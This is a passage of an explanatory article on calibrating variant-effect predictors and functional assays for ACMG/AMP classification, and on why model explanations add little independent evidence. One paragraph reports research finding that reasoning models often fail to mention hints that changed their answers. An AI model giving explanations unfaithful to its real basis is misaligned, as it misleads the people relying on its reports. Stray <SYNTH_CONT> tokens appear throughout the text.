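The window matters because an average over all high scores would overstate the evidence for a variant that barely clears the threshold, since variants far above it are much more often pathogenic. Because the prior is lower, each strength of evidence also needs a higher ratio to lead to the same classes: 2.41 for supporting, 5.79 for moderate and 33.5 for strong.

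These standards are demanding. If a collection has equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, a window of scores containing 60 pathogenic and 40 benign variants has a ratio of 1.5, which is too low to count even as supporting evidence. A window with 97 pathogenic and 3 benign variants has a ratio of about 32, still just below the threshold for strong evidence. For a score to qualify, Pejaver and colleagues also required the lower end of a confidence interval to meet the threshold at that score and every higher one.

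Even so, four programs (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could provide strong evidence for pathogenicity. The group then checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar later. In the strong range, the measured ratios were between 39 and 57, above the required 33.5, so a prediction can be good evidence.

The thresholds that the programs' developers recommended did much worse. For CADD, a widely used program, they recommended calling a variant damaging at a score of 20. The local ratio at that score was 0.157, which is moderate evidence that a variant is benign. About 65% of the rare variants in the population sample scored above the threshold, though only around 4% were likely to be pathogenic. Agreement between CADD and two other popular programs, SIFT and PolyPhen-2, at their recommended thresholds didn't reach supporting evidence of pathogenicity either.

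Pejaver and colleagues recommend that a laboratory choose one calibrated program before seeing its results, rather than search through several for the most impressive score. They declare that some of them had helped develop programs in the comparison. The test on later variants gives some protection against any resulting bias.

In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure for three newer programs: AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's predictor for missense variants; ESM1b, a language model trained on protein sequences; and VARITY_R, a predictor trained on rare variants. All three reached strong evidence for pathogenicity and at least moderate evidence for benignity. The table gives the score at which each strength of evidence for pathogenicity begins, with REVEL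 for comparison. For ESM1b, unlike the other programs, lower scores suggest more harm.

| Program | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 0.644 | 0.773 | 0.932 |
| AlphaMissense | 0.792 | 0.906 | 0.990 |
| VARITY_R | 0.675 | 0.842 | 0.965 |
| ESM1b | −10.7 | −12.2 | −24.0 |

Scores that count as strong evidence are uncommon, and no variant in the later test set reached ESM1b's threshold of −24. The developers' cut-offs, 0.564 for AlphaMissense and −7.5 for ESM1b, again fell short of the level for supporting evidence. Bergquist and colleagues object to AlphaMissense's developers describing 32% of all missense variants as "likely pathogenic", because the term has a fixed clinical meaning that a prediction alone cannot satisfy. They found at best modest improvements over the older programs.

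The calibration also shows that a score like 0.92 means little unless we know which tool produced it. From AlphaMissense, 0.92 is moderate evidence, worth 2 points. From REVEL, it is worth 3 points, a level between moderate and strong that the next edition of the rules will recognise. If the prior probability that the variant causes disease is 10%, the AlphaMissense score raises it to 32% and the REVEL score raises it to 50%.

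### Differences between genes

These thresholds come from variants pooled across nearly two thousand genes, and they can be wrong for any one gene. Suppose that, over the whole genome, 20% of pathogenic variants and 1% of benign ones score above some cut-off, a ratio of 20. Suppose also that the program gives high scores to most changes in one gene, perhaps because evolution has conserved the whole protein, so that 60% of its pathogenic variants and 30% of its benign ones score above the same cut-off. The ratio in that gene is only 2, and a laboratory using the genome-wide ratio would greatly overstate the evidence.

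This seems to be common. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) examined each range of REVEL and BayesDel scores separately in each of 3,668 disease-relevant genes. Only about 10% of these ranges contained enough classified variants to analyse, and about 70% of those had more wrong predictions than the ClinGen thresholds imply. Around 22% of the uncertain missense variants in the genes studied had scores in one of these problem ranges. The ranges with enough data may not be typical, since they come from the best-studied genes, but we can't take much reassurance from the other 90%, because they have too few classified variants to check.

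One remedy is to calibrate each gene separately, which Pejaver and colleagues endorse where there are enough variants. *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes software for calibrating predictors by gene or by disease. A well-studied heart gene might have enough known variants for this to work. Many genes have only a handful, so a gene-specific calibration would be mostly noise, and the genome-wide calibration may not fit them either.

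Variants outside protein-coding sequence are harder to assess. The Atlas score described earlier is a rank, and a rank alone doesn't give the likelihood ratio required for the calculation.

The raw predictions of AlphaGenome, the model behind the Atlas, have no agreed threshold either. When a user asked for a cut-off that could serve as supporting evidence, a member of the team replied, "We do not have a recommended cutoff." *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) suggests why a single threshold would not work. It compares the predicted effects of 20,549 variants with laboratory measurements in 15 regulatory regions, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. The predicted effects were typically spread more than twice as widely as the measured ones close to the start of a gene, but only about a tenth as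 widely far from it. The same raw score could therefore be unremarkable in one region and extreme in another.

With all the regions pooled, the AUROC for picking out variants with a measurable effect was about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Within single regions, the ranking was often useful, though in some it was almost unrelated to the measurements. Fifteen regions is a small sample, and the study tested raw scores for gene expression, not the Atlas score. Still, the results are a good reason to calibrate regulatory predictions region by region before treating them as evidence.

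### Why experiments need calibrating too

A functional assay directly measures how a variant affects the protein. Suppose a laboratory makes the woman's version of the protein and finds that the two chains pair only half as well as usual. Whether this is evidence that the variant can harm her heart depends on how harmless variants behave in the same test, and on whether variants in this gene cause disease through poor pairing.

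Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, drop the assumption that an established assay is strong evidence and give an assay weight only through validation. An evaluator first works out how the gene causes disease, then asks whether the general type of assay reflects that mechanism, then checks how well the particular laboratory's version performs, and only then applies the result to the variant. They also ask laboratories to report results as "functionally normal" or "functionally abnormal" rather than "benign" or "pathogenic", which are conclusions about disease. In some genes, for example, disease comes from a protein that is too active, so a test that looks only for lost activity could report a disease-causing variant as normal.

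A normal result has other limits. Many proteins do several jobs, and an assay may test only one. An experiment that starts from an already edited copy of the gene's message can't detect a variant that disrupts the editing. *Contemporary Insights Into the Genetics of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2020) also points to doubts about how well results in cells and animals carry over to patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the heart condition in the invented case.

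Validation means running the assay on control variants whose classes are already known from other evidence. The controls' classes mustn't rest on functional data, or the assay would be marking its own work. Brnich and colleagues call the resulting likelihood ratio the odds of pathogenicity, or OddsPath:

$$\text{OddsPath} = \frac{P_2\,(1-P_1)}{(1-P_2)\,P_1}$$

Here $P_1$ is the share of all controls that are pathogenic, and $P_2$ is the share among controls with an abnormal result. For example, *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* (2025) describes an assay of variants in the part of the cancer-related protein BRCA2 that binds another protein, PALB2. The assay correctly classified all 23 controls, of which 14 were pathogenic and 9 benign.

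If an assay classifies every control correctly, the formula divides by zero, so the method adds one imaginary error to each group of results. The abnormal group then has 14 pathogenic variants and 1 benign one, giving odds of 14 to 1. The odds among all the controls were 14 to 9. Dividing the first by the second gives 9, which is moderate evidence. Even an assay with no errors doesn't qualify as strong evidence here, because 23 controls are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate. With 19 pathogenic and 19 benign controls and no errors, the ratio would be 19, just above the threshold for strong evidence.

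Brnich and colleagues require an assay to have been tested on at least 11 controls, a mix of pathogenic and benign variants, to count as moderate-strength evidence without a formal calculation. Many older published assays tested only a few known variants or none. If two assays disagree about a variant, the better-validated one that more closely reflects the disease mechanism takes precedence. If neither is clearly better, the evaluator should not use either result.

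A laboratory result can provide stronger or weaker evidence. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* (2025) concerns SCN5A, a gene for a channel that carries sodium into heart cells, and Brugada syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder. The assay measures the electrical current through the channel. A current 4 or more standard deviations below the reference counts as strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic, one between 3 and 4 below as moderate evidence, and one between 2 and 3 below as supporting evidence. Smaller reductions count as evidence that the variant is benign. The measurement is continuous, like a model's score, and both are converted into evidence in much the same way.

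Newer experiments, including deep mutational scans, test hundreds or thousands of variants at once. Fayer (2025), in *Using genomic technology to transform how genetics is used*, calls them multiplexed assays of variant effect. In one common design, each cell receives one variant, and the cells grow under conditions where those with a faulty protein do badly. Sequencing before and after growth shows which variants have become scarcer. Such a dataset might already include a result for the woman's variant when she comes to the clinic.

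The scale makes calibration easier, because one experiment can include every known pathogenic and benign variant in the gene under identical conditions. But a gene with three classified benign variants still has only three benign controls, even if the experiment covers thousands of other changes. Brnich and colleagues hold that even a functional result with a ratio above 350 can't classify a variant unless at least one other type of evidence agrees. Bergquist and colleagues say the same about every source of evidence except high population frequency, which can establish by itself that a variant is benign.

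### Version 4

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are drafting version 4 of the rules. According to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, a third pilot launched on 14 July 2026, and corrections to the scoring calculator continued into late July. ClinGen warns on the calculator that it is "not intended for clinical use".

The draft classifies variants by points. According to Laner, a variant with 10 points or more is pathogenic, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 uncertain, −1 to −3 likely benign, and −4 or below benign. The threshold for benign rises from a 0.1% to a 1% probability of being pathogenic. Mighton and colleagues say that the new standards will also divide uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups, so a doctor could tell a variant at 19% from one at 81%.

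Version 4 also changes how predictions and experiments are grouped. A session description by ACMG (2025) divides the evidence into two types, with observations of people in one and predictive and functional data in the other. This makes sense because predictions and assays both concern what a variant does to a molecule, while patients and families show whether disease follows. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft format for recording classifications, adds up the points within each branch of evidence and caps each total. In its example, a variant that causes inherited hearing loss earns 5.5 points from affected patients, which the rules reduce to 5, and 7 points from functional data, toward a total of 16. The calculator also caps the combined points for predicted and functional data.

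The draft still allows predictions considerable weight. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave laboratories 30 test variants and the evidence for each. For 28 of them, more than 90% of classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, on the benign side or uncertain. One missense variant, labelled "Predict data only", was meant to reach 8 points, and all 25 classifications put it at likely pathogenic. One labelled as having functional data had the same target and the same result. The laboratories also received clinical information, so the first label probably means that the variant had predictions but no assay, and that observations of patients supplied some of its points.

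## Can an explanation make a prediction more likely to be true?

Model scores and experiments earn points because someone has measured how often results like them occur with disease. An explanation does not earn points just by accompanying a score. Suppose somebody calibrates the model in the invented case, and the woman's score of 0.92 turns out to be strong evidence. Her cardiologist also has the model's sensible explanation about a coiled coil. Having both feels more convincing than having the score alone, but the explanation came from the same model and the same DNA as the score. A reader who could make full use of the DNA would learn nothing about her heart from the explanation, but no real reader can, so an explanation sometimes helps. That help comes from what readers already know, from outside facts in the text, or from a record of how often predictions with that kind of explanation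 were right.

### The ideal reader

A program computes the explanation from the DNA sequence and the score. Anyone who has the sequence, the score and the program could therefore produce the explanation without examining a single patient, and would get the same sentence whether the variant is harmful or harmless. So for someone who already has the sequence $x$ and the score $\hat{y}$, the explanation $z$ has a likelihood ratio of

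$$\frac{P(z \mid x, \hat{y}, \text{pathogenic})}{P(z \mid x, \hat{y}, \text{benign})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

so it leaves the odds unchanged. It makes no difference if a language model words the explanation differently each time. The probability of a particular sentence might then be 0.3 instead of 1, but it is 0.3 in both cases, because the randomness in the wording has nothing to do with the patient.

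Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for decisions in general. A person has to choose an action $a$, such as whether to order a biopsy, without knowing the true state $s$, such as whether a disease is present. A utility function $u(a,s)$ scores each combination of action and state. The person sees some information $V$ before choosing. An ideal reasoner knows how often every possible $V$ occurs with every state, updates by Bayes' theorem and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The average result is

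$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid V=v\right]\right].$$

No one with the same information can do better than $R_V$ on average. Proposition 1 of the paper is then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}},$$

where $X$ is the features of the case, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $Z$ is an explanation computed from those two. The best achievable result is the same with the explanation as without it, whatever the decision.

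The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If you can generate one signal from another without making new observations, the new signal can't be more useful than the original for any decision. Such a signal is called a garbling of the original. A photocopy of a blood test is a garbling of the blood test, and so is a one-line summary of it. The summary may be easier to read, but it adds no information about the patient. An explanation is a garbling of the features and the prediction, even if it is perfectly clear and faithful.

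A corollary of the proposition is that the prediction also adds nothing if the reasoner has all the features that the model used. An ideal reasoner with the woman's DNA sequence would already know the correct probability that her variant is pathogenic, and would have no use for REVEL or AlphaMissense. No real person can work this out from the sequence, which is why the scores are useful. The proposition therefore can't show that explanations are useless to a cardiologist. It does show that an explanation contains no new observation of the patient, and that it helps a reader only by supplying something they couldn't work out from the input. Guo and colleagues accept that offering people an explanation assumes they fall short of the ideal.

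The argument also depends on what the question is about. In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one with toxic comments and one without, and asked which had produced a given output. The explanations listed sparse-autoencoder features, and the top three features contained nearly all the information useful for the decision. The same text can activate different features in the two models, so the explanation can depend on which model produced the text, and its likelihood ratio need not be 1. An explanation can therefore be good evidence about a model, but the cardiologist's question is about a patient's heart.

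### A reader who knows nothing about the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, start from the opposite kind of reader, one who knows nothing about the subject. They distinguish three things a person might understand. The first is the task, meaning the true relation between inputs and answers. The second is the model, meaning the relation between inputs and the model's predictions. The third is the model's errors, meaning the cases where those two relations disagree.

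Most explanation methods work from the model alone, so their output can teach people about the model. An explanation can help someone guess a prediction they haven't seen. Once they have seen the prediction, the explanation can't improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they already know something about the task.

The paper's example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but can't tell whether the association is correct. With or without the highlights, the alien's best policy is to accept every prediction, so someone in the alien's position can't do better with the model than the model does alone.

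This result assumes that the prediction is already the best the model can make from the input, which is often not true of real models. If the explanation contained something that could have improved the prediction, even the alien might learn to use it by keeping count of the results.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people in the United States judged from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a model's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. For 106 of them, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", which kept them from using most of what they knew about the task. These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

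The explanations also had an effect of their own. Seventy participants expected education to matter more than age and expected both to raise income. They agreed with 91% of predictions when the explanation fitted those expectations, but with 84% of the same predictions when the explanation was odd, such as one that credited a high income to being young. The explanations must therefore have caused the difference, although neither kind contained any new information about what anyone earned. Chen and colleagues invented the model's behaviour and measured agreement instead of accuracy, so we can't tell whether anybody made better decisions. They also say that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems.

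### Counting the same information twice

In a laboratory, the mistake would look like ordinary arithmetic. Leaving aside her variant's absence from population databases, the woman's strong score and a prior of 10% give a probability of 68%, so the variant is of uncertain significance. If someone at the laboratory then reads that the change disrupts a coiled coil and enters this as separate moderate evidence, the probability rises to 90% and the variant becomes likely pathogenic, although nobody has found another patient, run an experiment or consulted a second model. Her doctors might then test her relatives for the variant and reassure those who don't carry it.

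The explanation is an extreme case because it overlaps completely with what produced the score. Partial overlap is more common and harder to spot. Suppose two programs each flag 80 of 100 pathogenic variants and 20 of 100 benign ones, a ratio of 4 for each program. If their errors are independent, both programs flag 64 of the pathogenic variants and 4 of the benign ones, a ratio of 16, or 4 × 4. But if the programs learned from much the same data, they might both flag 76 pathogenic variants and 18 benign ones. The ratio for agreement is then only 4.2, so the second program adds almost no evidence.

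Real prediction programs do overlap in the information they use. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* compares predictions for a gene linked to Peutz–Jeghers syndrome with laboratory measurements. The best programs' scores correlated more closely with one another than with the measured activity, which the paper attributes to similar features and training data. Even so, the software in *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* (2025) raises the evidence by one level when several tools report the same strength, which would be right if the tools were independent. Two moderate predictions then count as one strong prediction, which raises the probability that a variant is pathogenic from 32% to 68%, given a prior of 10%.

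The variant guidelines contain several rules against counting the same evidence twice. One criterion treats a variant's location in a critical region of a protein as moderate evidence. Evolution tends to conserve such regions, and prediction programs already respond to conservation, so Pejaver and colleagues recommend that the prediction and the location together count for no more than strong evidence, or 4 points. If the laboratory had entered the coiled coil as a critical region, the woman's variant would have received 4 points for the score and 2 for the location. The limit would have cut the total from 6 back to 4, and the probability from 90% back to 68%.

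They set no such limit on combining a prediction with the variant's rarity, as long as the prediction program doesn't use population frequency directly. They also advise against combining a general predictor of harm from missense variants with a program that predicts a mechanism, such as loss of protein stability. Of their recommendations, this is the closest to a rule about explanations. A disruption profile like EVEE's is largely a list of predicted mechanisms, and it comes from the same underlying model as the score.

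Other criteria overlap because they draw on the same past cases. One applies when a different DNA change that produces the same amino acid swap is known to be pathogenic, and another applies when a different swap at the same position is known to be pathogenic. The expert panel for TP53, a gene linked to inherited cancer, limits their combined score to 4 points, according to *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* (2025). Laner lists avoiding double counting among the goals of version 4 of the rules.

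Limits of this kind stop a total from growing too large, but they don't prevent double counting below the limit, so two supporting criteria that restate one fact still earn 2 points. They also depend on people noticing that two criteria share a source. *Multi-State Structural Genomics Enables Large-Scale, Mechanistic, and Context-Specific Classification* (2026) proposes using one computational method for both the location criterion and the prediction criterion in ABCC6, a gene linked to diseases in which tissues calcify. Its location criterion includes well-established motifs as well as hotspots that the study itself identified. A variant in one of those hotspots could earn points twice from a single analysis.

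### What real readers can gain

Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation can help people who, like the cardiologist, fall between the ideal reasoner and the alien. Some people take in only a blurred version of the input, and they may find it easier to learn how explanations relate to outcomes than how thousands of raw features do. Others have accurate beliefs but too little time to act on them well, and an explanation may help them judge whether to accept the prediction. But an explanation doesn't help a person who has no idea how features, predictions and outcomes are related, unless it includes how likely the prediction is to be right.

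The same paper estimates the possible gain in a medical example, in which a model used chest X-rays to predict heart problems. Ideal use of the patient's data would improve decisions by about 25% over knowing only how common the condition was. The researchers tested four types of explanation, two based on important features and two on similar past cases. Each type contained far less useful information than the patient's data, so most of the possible benefit would have to come from helping doctors use those data better.

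If people make better decisions when they see an explanation, that doesn't prove the explanation's content helped them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they may have made people read more carefully or rely more on the model. In a second experiment, on judging whether reviews were positive or negative, explanations made almost no difference.

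An explanation is of more definite use when the reader knows a fact that the model lacks. In one version of the invented case, the score is high because the changed letter lies near the edge of the window of DNA that the model reads. The cardiologist knows that the edge of a window has nothing to do with heart muscle. If the explanation is faithful, she has good reason to distrust this score, even if the model has an excellent record overall. With the explanation, she can see where to apply what she already knew, which Chen and colleagues describe as activating a person's existing knowledge.

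A bad explanation can be more informative than a good one when a model nearly always produces good ones. Suppose experts find the explanation sensible for 95% of a model's correct predictions and 90% of its wrong ones. A sensible explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 90, or 1.06, which raises the probability that a prediction is correct from 68% to 69%. An explanation that relies on something irrelevant appears with 5% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones, so its ratio is 0.5 and it lowers the probability from 68% to 51%.

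The reader's knowledge can also be wrong. In research on fake hotel reviews, models treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The cue was useful for that dataset, but it looks irrelevant, and a sensible person might reject any prediction based on it. Chen and colleagues explain that the fake reviews came from people paid to write about Chicago hotels, and that people who invent a visit tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood, so they may name only the city. Somebody had to check the cue against the correct labels to find out that it was useful.

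An explanation may also contain facts from outside the model. EVEE's writing model receives background on the gene, so it could mention that a different change at the same position is known to cause disease. That fact is evidence under the ACMG/AMP rules, and it would be equally good evidence if the cardiologist had found it in ClinVar without using a model at all. The laboratory should trace the fact to its source and count it under the criterion it belongs to. Laner gives similar advice about classifications from databases and AI tools: never adopt one uncritically, and look for the evidence behind it. The laboratory also has to check whether the score already reflects the fact, since a model trained on ClinVar may have learned from the same neighbouring variant. (An explanation can also let the reader check the answer directly, as a mathematical proof does, but that is rarely possible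 with a variant.)

### Giving explanations a track record

Proposition 1 compares two people who both have the full input. But if someone sees only the score, the explanation may give them information from the input that the score left out. We can determine whether that information is useful by counting.

Suppose a model gave the same score to 1,000 variants that laboratories have since resolved, and that these variants are typical of the ones the cardiologist sees. Of the 1,000, 700 proved pathogenic. The model explained 400 of the scores by a change in splicing and the other 600 in some other way:

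| Explanation | Variants | Pathogenic | Share pathogenic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 400 | 340 | 85% | 2.43 |
| Anything else | 600 | 360 | 60% | 0.64 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 1 |

The splicing explanation came with 340 of the 700 pathogenic variants (48.6%) and 60 of the 300 benign ones (20%). The ratio of these shares is 2.43, a little above the 2.08 needed for supporting evidence. Because every variant in the table has the same score, this ratio measures what the explanation adds to the score, and the laboratory can multiply it by the score's likelihood ratio without counting any evidence twice.

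The woman's explanation is about a coiled coil, so her variant belongs with the other 600. If the cardiologist had been working from the 70% for the score alone, the explanation should lower that estimate to 60%, even if it sounds as convincing as one about splicing. The counts don't depend on how an explanation sounds, or even on whether it is faithful to the model.

Whether the extra information is useful depends on the decision. A laboratory that had to classify every variant as pathogenic or benign would call all 1,000 pathogenic, with or without the explanations, and would be right 700 times. A doctor who acts only when the probability is at least 80% would never act on the score alone. With the explanations, the doctor would act on 400 variants and be right 340 times.

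This example breaks the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' theorem, because the model's score was not the best it could have produced. Its developers could use the same counts to give the two groups different scores, 85% and 60%. The type of explanation would then add nothing, since the score would already include it. Chen and colleagues recommend including information about errors in explanations. For example, a system could tell its users that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

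Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested whether the explanations of a real model contain information of this kind. They gave a language model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a passage questions unlike those in its training data. For each answer, an explanation method estimated how much each word had mattered. They added up these estimates by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. They trained a second, simple model on 500 answers marked right or wrong to predict from those totals whether a new answer was right. For comparison, they trained a version with the same information about the words but no explanations.

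On one set of questions, where each passage included an added sentence meant to trick the model, the explanations raised the second model's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones from 63.6% to 70.3%. On two sets of more ordinary questions, the gains were about 1 percentage point. The explanations seem to have helped most when the model's mistakes had a common cause that was visible in which words it relied on. In each case, the second model needed answers marked right or wrong to learn which patterns went with mistakes.

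The track record of a type of explanation should be assessed as carefully as that of a score. If only 20 variants had come with a splicing explanation and 17 were pathogenic, the share would still be 85%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 62% to 97%. A developer who sorts the same 1,000 variants into 50 types of explanation will probably find a few that look predictive by chance, so the promising ones need to be tested on new variants.

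The type of explanation may also reflect evidence that the laboratory already counts. Variants near a splice site are more likely to disrupt splicing, and the model is also more likely to give an explanation about splicing for them. Suppose that 85% of high-scoring variants near splice sites are pathogenic whatever explanation the model gives. A laboratory that gave points for both the location and the explanation would then be counting the location twice. To find out whether the explanation adds information, the laboratory would have to compare variants with the same score and location but different explanations.

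## How can a prediction with a good explanation still be false?

Even when a type of explanation has an excellent record, some of the predictions it accompanies will be wrong. This can happen in two ways. The explanation may misdescribe the model, so the reader weighs a reason that had little to do with the score. Or the model may have used the feature the explanation names, but that feature may be a poor guide to disease.

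### Explanations that misdescribe the model

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested how well common explanation methods describe DNA models. They chose a task where biologists already know much of the answer. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and control gene activity, and each prefers a short DNA sequence, called a motif.

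The researchers trained three DNA models to predict whether a factor attaches to a stretch of DNA. They trained on about 289,000 sequences and held out chromosome 9 for testing. They ran five explanation methods, each of which scores the positions in a sequence by how much they mattered to the prediction. In-silico mutagenesis, for example, changes one letter at a time and records how far the prediction moves. For more than 88,000 sequences, a database of experimentally supported binding sites showed where the motif was.

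The five transcription factors were chosen to test the methods in different ways. CTCF and MAX have long, clear motifs that any sound method should find, while GATA1's motif is only about six letters long. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could predict their binding from the mix of letters without recognising a motif.

All five methods explained the same predictions by the same models, but they often disagreed about which positions mattered. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was below 0.4 for every pair of methods, and for one pair it was −0.021. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 positions that each method ranked highest. The closest pair had a Jaccard similarity (the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.494. They describe this as agreement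 on fewer than half of the most important positions, but two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13. The other pairs overlapped less, and a researcher who runs only one method can't see these disagreements.

To test faithflness, the researchers masked positions in order of their supposed importance and measured how the prediction changed. If an explanation has found what the model relies on, the prediction should drop quickly. In the model they report most fully, some methods, including in-silico mutagenesis, did fairly well on this test for CTCF. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high through most of the masking, whichever method chose the positions. This is probably because the model was using the overall mix of letters, in which case no short list of important positions could have been right.

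In the last test, the researchers took the stretch of each sequence with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped the known motif. For CTCF, the median overlap was above 0.5 with every method. For GATA1 and MAX, medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, although MAX was meant to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, most overlaps were close to zero. A missed motif doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the model may not have used the motif. But a biologist who assumed the highlighted letters were the binding site would be wrong whether or not the explanation was faithful.

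Even with results like these, it was easy to find a sequence where the highlighted letters fell neatly on the motif. Zhou and colleagues think published examples are often found this way. They used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that applied such methods in genomics, and checked 100 of its readings by hand. In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single explanation method. Most papers showed only one to three successes, which is too few to judge how often a method succeeds. Fewer than 3% reported laboratory experiments to check the explanations.

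These figures don't apply directly to EVEE, since none of the three models was Evo 2 and the methods score positions in the DNA instead of named features. Named features can also mislead, because a sparse autoencoder has so many that some will match a biological concept by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on language models with versions in which part of the system was fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, and their features worked about as well for editing a model's behaviour. On artificial data with known ingredients, trained autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. A feature that matches "coiled coil" is therefore weak evidence that the model itself works with coiled coils, unless it matches clearly better than a random feature does.

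Written reasoning can be unfaithful too, even when a model explains its own answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention hints more often. In EVEE, the explanation is even less directly connected to the score, because the language model that writes the explanation didn't produce the score.

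### Faithful explanations of a crude rule

Better methods could in principle fix all of that, but they would not help if the model relied on something only loosely connected with disease.

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 variants. Half truncate a gene, meaning they cut its protein short. The other half are silent, meaning they change a DNA letter but not the protein's amino acids.

| Type | Pathogenic | Benign |
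|---|---|---|
| Truncating | 450 | 50 |
| Silent | 10 | 490 |

Suppose a program looks only at a variant's type, and scores every truncating variant 0.90 and every silent one 0.02. Its explanation for a high score is "this variant cuts the protein short". That explanation describes the program faithfully, is true of the variant, and would seem sensible to any biologist. But the program gives the same explanation for 50 benign variants as for the 450 pathogenic ones, so the explanation does not distinguish between them.

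The program has a high AUROC of 0.94, counting ties as half. There are 460 × 540 = 248,400 ways to pair a pathogenic variant with a benign one. The program ranks 220,500 pairs correctly and 500 wrongly, and gives both variants the same score in the other 27,400. Among truncating variants alone, or silent variants alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The scores are also well calibrated, since 90% of the variants scored 0.90 are pathogenic.

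Only 11% of the pairs compare two variants of the same type. A much better program that kept the types in the same order and also ranked 90% of those same-type pairs correctly would have an overall AUROC of 0.99. The overall AUROC therefore barely distinguishes a program that can judge individual variants from one that only recognises their type, which the doctor already knows.

In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) evaluated large AI models that other researchers had credited with unprecedented accuracy across the genome, including in DNA that doesn't code for protein. They found that the results were inflated because pathogenic variants are more common in some genomic contexts than in others. They therefore identify the best model for each type of variant separately. The overall AUROC that Goodfire reports for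 EVEE could be inflated for the same reason.

The invented table is close to what geneticists see. In *Evolutionary constraint and population variation across coagulation genes*, which covers 34 blood-clotting genes, rare variants that destroy a gene's product were almost all pathogenic, except in one gene. Silent variants were mainly benign. Missense variants, like the woman's, varied widely by gene. Most in F8 were pathogenic, while most in F5 were benign.

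Even on a test with only missense variants, a program can score well with a crude rule based on which gene each variant is in. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, using 10,456 missense variants that had entered two clinical databases after a cut-off date. Their simplest program gave every variant in a gene the same score, which was the share of that gene's earlier variants that the databases listed as pathogenic. It used no information about the particular change, but its AUROC was 0.74, about as good as the best measure of evolutionary conservation. AlphaMissense, which does use that information, reached 0.88.

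Rastogi and colleagues then built a smaller set of 2,140 variants, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene, so that knowing the gene wouldn't help. Many programs trained on clinical labels did worse on this set, but programs trained without them, including AlphaMissense, did not. Some of the lost accuracy was legitimate, because genes differ in how much change they tolerate. The rest reflects which genes researchers have chosen to study, and nobody has found a clean way to separate the two.

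In the same way, using rarity can make a program look better than it is. Benign variants tend to be more common than pathogenic ones, so a program that uses population frequency gets the easy cases right. The version of BayesDel that uses frequency did better overall than the version that doesn't, but it did worse at telling pathogenic variants from the very rarest benign ones. The woman's variant is absent from population databases, so her doctor needs to know how the program performs on very rare variants.

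### Positions that rarely mutate

Many programs rely on conservation, and treat a change as more likely to be harmful if the sequence at that position has stayed the same across many species. But the sequence can also stay the same because mutations seldom arise there.

How strongly a lack of change suggests that a position is essential depends on how often the position mutates. As a rough calculation, suppose that two positions have no function, and that over the stretch of evolution a program compares, the first would change 5 times on average and the second 0.5 times. If changes arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is 0.7% at the first position and 61% at the second. An essential position would show no changes in either case, so finding none multiplies the odds that a position is essential by about 150 at the higher mutation rate, but by only 1.6 at the lower one. A program that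 treats the two alike will overestimate harm where mutations are rare and underestimate it where they are common.

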